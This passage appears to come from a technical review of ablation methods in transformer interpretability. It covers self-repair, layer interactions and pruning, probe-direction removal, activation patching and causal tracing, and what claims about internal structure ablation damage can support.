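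Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining logits when the residual stream's norm shrinks. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, after capping each token's value between 0 and 100%, and they describe the number as directional rather than precise. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model repairs 60% of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

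They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of a layer-30 head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

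### New support or less opposition

The same damage can result from two different responses. In this table, a layer contributes 1.0 to a logit in the intact model, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.3.

| Response | Later layers, intact | Later layers, ablated | Logit, intact | Logit, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Opposition stops | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

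In the first row, the ablation hides most of the layer's contribution because a later layer starts supplying a replacement. In the second row, later layers were already cancelling 0.7 of what the layer wrote, so its net contribution was only 0.3, which the damage measures correctly. The layer still isn't idle, since it writes a large vector that other layers respond to.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually the second kind of response. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They set these core neurons to a series of values, each labeled by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the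 statement, and −1 sets it to its value for the other version.

They then measured how much each of 81 later components (neurons or other fixed directions in the weights) contributed to the verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would give a flat line followed by a rise. They found that a straight line fitted well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

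Here $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is the response to the core neurons. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so they opposed the core neurons in the intact model and did so less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two intermediate doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The slope also tended to be steeper where the core neuron's output direction matched the later component's input weights, as expected if the opposition is a permanent feature of the model.

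Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't describe later components in general. They also found that the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. Skipping a whole layer changes the stream far more than adjusting one neuron, so a line fitted within the natural range may not predict its effect. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. That doesn't refute the 30% estimate for attention heads, which comes from ordinary text and a different definition of the response.

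Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token the model is already predicting, almost stopped doing so. In a further test, the experimenters left the retrieval heads running but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. Only the suppression heads responded. The backup heads must therefore respond to something other than the missing direct input, perhaps to changes in the layers in between.

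Adjacent layers also oppose each other in models that haven't been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layer updates over about 100,000 tokens in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two updates are equally long, this means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't show this opposition on average. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Skipping a layer should therefore weaken the correction that follows, so the damage reflects the part of the skipped layer's update that would have survived correction. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so the pattern can't be the whole explanation.

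A backup head is easy to overlook when heads are removed one at a time, because it does little until another head is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on eight backup heads documented in earlier work on GPT-2 Small. These heads help supply the right name when a sentence mentions two people. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone gave the backups an AUC of 0.60. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.60 is only slightly better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

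### Many short paths

Removing a layer can also do little damage without any reaction from later layers. For two layers with functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, the stream at the end is

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\bigl(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\bigr).$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(x_0) + f_2(f_1(x_0))$, and the output would be a sum over four paths. One path bypasses both layers, two pass through one layer each, and one passes through both. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ paths, and skipping a layer removes the half that pass through it.

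*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* gives this account and argues that most of the paths that matter are short. Deleting ten blocks from the 54-block image classifier leaves only one path in 1,024, yet the error rose to just 0.2. Short paths are more likely to survive the deletion, with 34% of those through five blocks remaining, compared with 0.04% of those through 27 blocks, the average length. This would explain the mild damage if the classifier depends mainly on short paths.

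*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers indirect support for the view that a deep residual network works like a collection of shallow ones. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. This shows that a shallow network can learn the task, but it doesn't show how the trained deep network works. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes the collection as dynamic, attributes most of the change to the scale factor in batch normalisation, and argues that deep residual networks keep the advantage of depth.

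For transformers, the path count is only a guide, because the layers aren't linear and a later layer may need two earlier updates together. *The Hydra Effect* provides some evidence that layers depend only loosely on each other, since ablating one attention sublayer changed few of the later ones. An experimenter can distinguish short paths from self-repair by recording the later layers' updates. If the damage is small and these updates stay the same, the ablated layer's own contribution to the metric was small. If the updates change in a way that offsets the loss, self-repair has occurred.

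### The interaction of two layers

Removing two layers together can reveal work that neither single removal shows. Let $c(i)$ be the rise in loss when layer $i$ is missing, and $c(i,j)$ the rise when both are missing. Their interaction is

$$I(i,j) = c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j).$$

Suppose either of two layers can supply a fact the model needs. Removing one leaves the loss unchanged, and removing both raises it by 0.5 nats. The interaction, which is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone, is +0.5. If the fact instead has to pass through both layers in turn, removing either one raises the loss by 0.5 nats and removing the other as well adds nothing, so the interaction is −0.5. A sweep that removes one layer at a time would find zero damage for each layer of the first pair and 0.5 nats for each layer of the second, although removing both layers of either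 pair raises the loss by the same amount.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, gives figures for GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, on Wikipedia text.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 20.17 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 20.23 | 0.053 |
| 13 | 20.43 | 0.063 |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 0.111 |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 0.201 |

The rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity ratio, so $c(5,15) = \ln(21.45/19.19) = 0.1113$ nats. The two single rises, added before rounding, total 0.1026 nats. The interaction is therefore about +0.009 nats, and the effects of removing the two layers are nearly additive. When layer 13 is also removed, the joint rise exceeds the sum of the three single rises by 0.036 nats.

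Garcia reports that removing layers 5 and 15 together raises perplexity by 11.8%, compared with 10.5% if their separate effects added. But percentages compound, so two layers with no interaction would give $1.051 \times 1.054 = 1.108$, or a 10.8% increase. Computing interactions from the loss avoids this compounding.

The PyTorch listing that selects a layer at run time can also measure pairs of layers if its single layer number is replaced with a set of layer numbers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, of which 171 are at most six layers apart.

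### Every subset of layers in four models

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured interactions on a much larger scale. They divided Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B into groups of two adjacent layers and tested every subset of up to six groups, or up to four in Qwen3-14B. They also tested every subset of up to three single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, for a total of about 53,000 pruned models. They scored each model by its rise in loss on 16 passages of Wikipedia text, each 256 tokens long.

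To measure the interactions between groups, Su and colleagues computed the average gap between the damage from removing several groups together and the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, as a share of the average joint damage. This share rose from 21% with two groups removed to 50% with six in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 7% to 25% in Llama.

Each model had three to five critical groups, usually near the beginning, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. The interactions between these groups were large and negative because the loss saturates. Once the model has stopped predicting text, removing another essential layer can't make it much worse. If two such removals raise the loss by 6 nats each and by 7 nats together, the interaction is −5, but this isn't evidence that the layers share a function. These negative values can also distort a search for layers to prune.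 When Su and colleagues predicted joint damage from single and pairwise terms alone, the subsets predicted to be best had perplexities between 189 and 226,000 times those of the actual best subsets.

Among the remaining groups, interactions were positive and weakened with distance. Su and colleagues fitted an exponential decay with a decay length of 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. By these fits, about 13% of the interaction remains at a distance of six layers in Gemma and 39% in Llama. Beyond about ten layers, the measured interactions were close to zero. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 5 and 15 are ten layers apart and barely interact, which fits this pattern, but one pair is little evidence.

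Neighbouring layers interact most, so removing a contiguous block is a poor choice. The table shows how much higher perplexity was after removing the best block than after removing the best subset of the same size.

| Model | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
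| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

From four groups on, every best subset was split into two or three separate runs, and the best block was 18% to 588% worse.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a sweep to decide which layers to remove together. The layers with the smallest single damages tend to be adjacent. When four groups were chosen by single damage, each did little damage when removed alone because the other three were still in place. Removing all four gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma.

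Su and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no training, replacing each removed run with one linear map. They fitted the map to reproduce the stream after the run from the output of the last MLP before it. With this repair, the best choice became a single block, or a block and one other run. The interaction share for the largest subsets fell from 57% to 28% in Llama and from 66% to 52% in Gemma. Much of the extra damage from removing neighbours therefore comes from losing something a linear map can approximate.

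### Why neighbouring layers interact

Su and colleagues tested five explanations for the positive interactions and rejected four of them.

Removing two layers might push the residual stream further from its normal range than later layers can handle. Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with its mean update. The interaction between neighbours remained, at +0.55 nats compared with +0.38 for plain removal, and they conclude that it comes from the lost computation. This rules out the missing mean update as the cause. It is weaker evidence against unfamiliar inputs in general, because training never produced a stream with two updates fixed at their averages either.

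If later layers restore much of what removing one layer takes away, removing two layers might prevent that restoration. Su and colleagues measured the share of the removed update that later layers restored. That share had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the interactions between pairs of removed layers, compared with 0.72 for the distance in depth between the two layers.

Loss can rise faster as an error grows, so two effects that only add up in the residual stream could still have a positive interaction. But the curvature term was +0.24 for distant groups, whose measured interaction was zero, so the loss's curvature can't explain why interactions fade.

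When both layers were removed together, the change in the logits differed by 50% to 70% from the sum of the changes when each was removed alone. Most of the interaction between the two removals therefore probably arises inside the network, not in the softmax and the loss.

Neighbouring layers may compute similar things. Su and colleagues compared the updates of two groups of layers using CKA, a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, and controlled for the distance between the groups. Similarity correlated with the interaction between the groups in Qwen3-1.7B (0.37) and Llama (0.36). The correlations in Qwen3-14B (0.11) and Gemma (−0.06) were not distinguishable from zero. This is the only explanation with any support, and that support was found in only half of the models.

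The restoration result need not conflict with the 70% repair in the Chinchilla model, because the two experiments measured different things. The 70% refers to one logit after the loss of one attention sublayer. Su and colleagues removed two attention sublayers and two MLPs at a time and measured how much of the missing update reappeared. A later layer can restore a logit without reproducing the vector that originally supported it. Strong repair also may not explain the pattern of interactions, because if later layers repaired 70% of the loss for every middle layer, that figure would not predict which pairs interact.

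A sharper test would remove group $i$, record how much each later group $j$ adds to the repair, and correlate that amount with $I(i,j)$. If self-repair causes the interactions, they should be largest for the later groups that add most to the repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a relation of this kind for the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, but that result covers only a handful of heads on one well-studied task, and the question is still open for whole layers.

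### Layers that Wikipedia text does not need

Su and colleagues also compared the subsets chosen for low perplexity with those chosen by ShortGPT's method, which removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. In both cases they removed a quarter of the layers and applied the linear repair.

| Model | Choice of layers | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None removed | 13.7 | 68.4% |
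| | Lowest perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| | ShortGPT | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None removed | 15.0 | 80.8% |
| | Lowest perplexity | 21.9 | 24.7% |
| | ShortGPT | 48.2 | 68.4% |

In both models, removing a subset of middle layers harmed the prediction of Wikipedia text less than removing the deep layers ShortGPT chose, but it reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Without the middle layers, the model still put most of its probability on the four answer letters and didn't choose the same letter every time. The missing layers therefore probably helped it choose the correct answer, rather than follow the answer format. A sweep that measured only perplexity would have ranked these layers among the least important.

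### Deletion, replacement and interchange

Researchers also call a layer redundant when another layer resembles it. Garcia separates four tests that can give different answers.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a small effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Skips layer $i$ | The model can run without layer $i$ |
| Replacement | Copies layer $j$'s weights into layer $i$ | Layer $j$ can do layer $i$'s job |
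| Interchange | Swaps the weights of layers $i$ and $j$ | Their order hardly matters |
| Averaging | Merges the two layers' weights | The two sets of weights are compatible |

Swapping two layers, as the interchange test does, can leave the output unchanged even when both layers are needed. Suppose one layer always adds $(1, 0)$ to the stream and the next always adds $(0, 1)$, so that together they add $(1, 1)$. Swapping them gives the same sum, but deleting the second leaves only $(1, 0)$, and replacing it with a copy of the first gives $(2, 0)$.

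Garcia used the replacement and interchange tests to choose layers for deletion in two models and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | +2.5% | +11.2% |
| | 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% |
| | 5 | +45.4% | +116.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | +9.2% | +9.2% |
| | 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% |
| | 5 | +85.0% | +84.7% |

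In Qwen3-8B, the interchange test found much safer layers to delete. The figures for three and five layers come from a version Garcia restricted to a cluster of similar layers. Without that restriction, the rises were 15.3% and 55.1%, still far below those for replacement. In Llama, the two tests tied but selected different layers. For three deletions, interchange selected layers 24 to 26 and replacement selected 9 to 11. A random choice of three layers did equally well, at +40.4%, so neither test helped with three deletions.

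In Llama, measuring the effect of deletion directly worked better than the other two tests. A search that removed one layer at a time and measured the loss again after each step chose layers 10, 11 and 25, and removing them raised perplexity by 28.3%. The other tests had both chosen contiguous blocks, which Su and colleagues also found to be a poor choice for this model. In Qwen3-8B, the same search did about as well as interchange.

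The largest disagreement between tests came from merging layers by averaging their weights. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium were the most similar pair by the replacement test, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but averaging the two raised it by 677%. Garcia attributes this to the layers computing nearly the same function with different weights, so that the averaged weights compute neither layer's function.

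## Which claims about internal structure the damage can support

Suppose a model completes prompts such as "The capital of France is" correctly 95% of the time, but 40% of the time when a hook skips layer 12. A researcher could report that the model is sensitive to the loss of layer 12. The claim that layer 12 stores capital cities needs much more evidence, although papers make both claims from similar numbers.

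| Claim about layer 12 | What the fall from 95% to 40% shows | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sensitive to skipping it | The whole claim, for these prompts | An interval over prompts |
| The model needs what it computes from these prompts | Only that a zero update does harm | Mean or optimal ablation, a size-matched null |
| It is specific to capitals | Nothing | The same ablation on other tasks |
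| It is sufficient for the answer | Nothing | Patching from a matched prompt, or a keep-only test |
| It stores or computes capitals | Very little | Predictions, made beforehand, of which answers change and how |

The rows are ordered roughly by how much evidence each claim needs, from least to most. Establishing one claim does not necessarily establish another, because a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being specific.

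### Needed on which inputs

Saying that a model needs a layer can mean just that the model does worse without it, and damage from zeroing the layer shows this. But claims about internal structure usually mean that the model needs the information the layer computes. Damage from zeroing doesn't establish this, since the model may need only the layer's average update. Small damage doesn't rule it out either, since later layers can compensate for the missing update.

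Even a well-controlled result holds only for the kind of input tested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every string labelled false failed both conditions. A model could score perfectly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The models' answers on unfamiliar strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, showed which rule each had learned.

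They then forced every attention head to give equal weight to all the positions it could see. This is milder than zero-ablation because the heads still add an average to the stream. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings, scored by the nesting rule, changed substantially. Across models, the two changes in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24.

That correlation would probably have been low in any case, because accuracy on familiar strings started at 99% or higher and barely moved, leaving little variation to correlate. The difference in the size of the effects is better evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but are unreliable elsewhere, so a small effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

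The warning is even clearer in some of their one-layer models, which classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. That shortcut would have failed on half of the false training strings, but the models were nearly perfect on familiar data, so they must have used something else there. An ablation study on familiar strings could have missed the mechanism that determined how the models classified unfamiliar ones.

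### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Many studies remove less than a layer. A researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from the residual stream, and then deletes the direction the probe uses. With $h$ for the stream and $w$ for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablated stream is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w .$$

The researcher then concludes that the model needed the quantity if it fails at its task, and that it didn't if nothing happens. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that both inferences rest on the false assumption that the deletion removed the quantity from the stream.

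Suppose the stream holds a value $y$ in two coordinates, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. The ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on the ablated stream can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model fails at the task if later layers read the first coordinate and still performs it if they read the second, even though $y$ remains in the stream in both cases.

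Jiang trained four-layer models of five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones so far (parity), the running product of a series of permutations, and the current depth of nested brackets. Jiang then ablated one direction and fitted a new probe, whose accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 models.

A large drop in task accuracy still shows that later layers use the probe's direction in particular, because deleting random directions along which the stream varied about as much did almost no damage. The drop can't show how the model would do if the quantity were absent.

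To come closer to that test, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work:

1. Fit a probe and delete its direction.
2. Fit a new probe on what remains and delete that direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
4. Delete all the collected directions while the model runs, and measure the damage.
5. Compare this with deleting the same number of random directions.

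The table gives damage as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model, on the tasks.

| Model and task | Directions removed | Damage, probe directions | Damage, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, permutations | about 96 of 128 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
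| Pythia-160M, parity | about 140 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On parity and permutations, deleting the whole set of directions removed nearly all the accuracy of most models, although deleting a single direction had suggested that they hardly used the quantity. The size of this reversal is uncertain, because Jiang reports single-direction damage of at most 4.9% on these tasks in the main text, but 19% and 32% for two parity models in an appendix. The bracket rows show why the random comparison matters. Removing 100 of 128 directions destroys so much of the stream that accuracy falls by more than half even when the directions are chosen at random.

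The stronger test also has gaps. In the pretrained models, only four of 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out, so in the other 12 the probe could still read some of the quantity. The test also removes only what a linear probe can read. One small Mamba model still solved the parity task after 23 directions had been deleted and a new probe scored at chance. The directions were deleted at the model's last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow, so either the normalisation made the answer linearly readable again or the probe had missed it.

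The refitting check is easy when a whole layer is skipped, because the ablated layer's output is its input, $x_{l-1}$, and a new probe on the ablated stream is therefore a probe on the stream that enters the layer. If that probe decodes "Paris" from the input to layer 12, skipping the layer doesn't remove the answer from the stream. Layer 12 may still move the answer to another position or convert it into a form that later layers can use, but it isn't where the model first retrieves it.

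### Readable at one depth, fragile at another

Jiang found that, on the bracket task in three pretrained models, the layer where a probe works best is not the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Damage there | Most damaging layer | Damage there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
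| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

The abstract of *Refit the Probe* states that the two layers differ in every pretrained model, but this holds only for brackets. On parity and permutations, both measures peaked at layer 11 in Pythia-160M.

The mismatch in Pythia-160M is also less clear than it appears in the table. The probe was at or near its highest accuracy from layer 6 onwards, so fractions of a point decided which layer scored best. Jiang warns about such ties and elsewhere uses the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum. That rule gives a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the training run, a range that includes the layer whose ablation does the most damage. The Mamba result is more convincing because the damage fell from 46% to 0.7% over the model's last four layers while the probe became more accurate.

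For parity, deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one at 22 of Mamba's 24 layers and 10 of Pythia-160M's 12. The damage at those layers was small, and without the random comparison a researcher might have taken it as a sign that the models depended weakly on parity.

### Specific to one task

Measuring the same ablation on a second task tests whether the damage is specific to the first, and often it isn't. In GPT-2 small, for example, Huang found that ablating heads selected for word copying did much of the same damage to arithmetic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extends the comparison to six tasks, including addition, logic, name prediction and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters.

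For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They zero-ablated the circuit on 200 new prompts and compared the result with removing a random set of components from outside it, meant to match it in size and in its mix of attention heads and MLPs. Their measure of necessity is

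$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}} .$$

Specificity here is the fall in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average fall on that task when another task's circuit is removed. If a model loses 50 points on addition without the addition circuit and an average of 48 without another task's circuit, the specificity is 2 points. EAP-IG and RelP in the table are the two methods of estimating importance.

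| Parts removed | Method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

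Circuits made of heads and MLPs were necessary but hardly specific. Mean ablation gave nearly the same averages as zero ablation, which rules out the choice of zero as the explanation.

The contents of the circuits explain much of the first row. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits contained roughly 19 to 24 of the model's 26 MLPs. Any two such sets overlap heavily, and removing either one disables most of the model's MLPs, so similar damage on every task is expected. The size of these sets also undermines the random control, because too few MLPs remain outside the circuit to form a matching set. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the number of MLPs removed. RelP circuits in this model had a smaller share of MLPs, and their necessity was 0.11, compared with 0.47 for EAP-IG.

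Specificity is possible at this scale. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Addition was the only one of the six tasks with such a result.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they described individual prompts poorly. With EAP-IG, the neurons in a task's circuit made up a median of 3.9% of the neurons important for any one prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers split the residual stream into features, which are learned directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Removing the 256 features shared by most of the name-prediction prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers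 conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts.

A layer contains an MLP and a set of attention heads, so it is a coarser unit than any in this study. That makes it a poor candidate for a task-specific component, but the study removed many components at once, so it doesn't show whether any single layer is task-specific. Nepal and colleagues compared only mathematics and trivia, which is weak evidence that a layer is specific to mathematics, because the same layer might matter just as much for translation or code.

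### Sufficient for the answer

A layer sweep, which ablates one layer at a time, can detect layers that are necessary for a behavior but can miss layers that are sufficient for it. If a model needs layers 5 and 12 together to name a capital, ablating either one disrupts the answer, even though neither is sufficient. If either layer can supply the answer alone, neither is necessary, and the sweep misses both.

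To test sufficiency, the experimenter can patch an activation from one run into another. The model processes the matched prompt "The capital of Italy is", and a hook replaces layer 12's update with the one it produced for "The capital of France is". If $\ell$ is the logit of "Paris", the recovery is

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{Italy}}}{\ell_{\text{France}} - \ell_{\text{Italy}}} .$$

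A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it raised the logit to its value in the France run.

Jiang patched the residual stream of Mamba-130M at the answer position after layer 22, with one layer remaining. The recovery was 0.975 on parity and 0.984 on brackets. These figures show that the stream at this point almost determines the answer, but they are weak evidence about layer 22 itself, because the stream also contains everything the earlier layers added. Patching after the last layer would give a recovery of 1 whatever that layer does. Testing a layer's own contribution requires a hook that patches only its update $u_l$.

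Patching keeps all the other layers running, so the layer may be sufficient only in combination with them. A keep-only test is stricter because it ablates everything except the chosen components. Oskin's experiments showed that its result depends heavily on what replaces the ablated components, so a claim of sufficiency should specify the replacement.

### Storing and computing

Some researchers have tried to confirm where a model stores a fact by editing the weights there. The layer to edit in ROME, a widely used editing method, was chosen with the help of causal tracing, which resembles the patching test above. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. The experimenter then restores the original MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token and measures how much of the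 correct answer's probability returns.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer made the model give a false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

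Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain within each layer. This ceiling partly explains the low correlations. But it is also a reason to doubt that tracing shows where to edit, since edits worked at layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing problem. When the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noised prompt, as tracing does, tracing predicted success to some extent, but choosing a fixed early-to-middle layer still worked better.

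Editing success was also essentially unrelated to localisation with other causal localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets. The main experiments restore activations instead of ablating them, so they are only indirect evidence on whether the damage from skipping a layer would predict editing success. But they do show that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. If changing layer 12's weights makes the model name Lyon as the capital of France, changing layer 20's weights might do so too.

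A more general objection comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, in which Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers fully understand. They disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded whether three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling some of the rest stopped only one.

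The last group includes transistors that Donkey Kong needs and the other two games don't. Many ablation studies would label these "Donkey Kong transistors", which is wrong because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only this one of the three games happens to need at start-up. Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern wouldn't carry over to other games. The lesions were cleaner than any in a brain and showed which transistors each game needed, but the results didn't lead to a description of registers, adders and instructions.

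The same objection applies to a layer sweep that ends by giving a name to the layer whose ablation does the most damage. The objection is weaker when ablation is one of several tests and a hypothesis predicts the result beforehand. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a certain transistor passes the carry from the lowest binary digit to the next. If so, disabling it should make every sum with a carry from the lowest digit come out 2 too low. For example, $1 + 1$ should become 0 and $3 + 1$ should become 2, while $2 + 1$, which has no carry, should stay correct. Few other hypotheses predict this pattern, whereas thousands of faults could stop a game from starting.

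The claim about layer 12 can be made equally falsifiable. If the layer fetches the capital and writes it at the last word of the prompt, then skipping it at that position alone should cause most of the damage. The damage should be much smaller on prompts that state the capital a sentence earlier and on questions about a country's language. Patching in the update from the Italian prompt should make the model answer "Rome" for France, not just lower the probability of "Paris". The experimenter should write down these predictions, with thresholds, before running the model. Confirming them would still not prove the account, because an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that normal inputs don't use, as Liu and Chen showed with the pathways they planted.

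Ablation results can contradict a reasonable prediction about what a component does. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found attention heads that distinguish the positions where the nesting goes wrong, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. If the heads implemented the rule, ablating them should have lowered accuracy. It did for one type of head, which always attends more to the faulty positions. But accuracy rose when they ablated the more common type, which switches between faulty and sound positions depending on how the string ends. Single-head ablation and mean ablation gave the same pattern. The second type of head is therefore a useful sign of which rule a model has learned, even though it interferes with that rule on the strings that test it.
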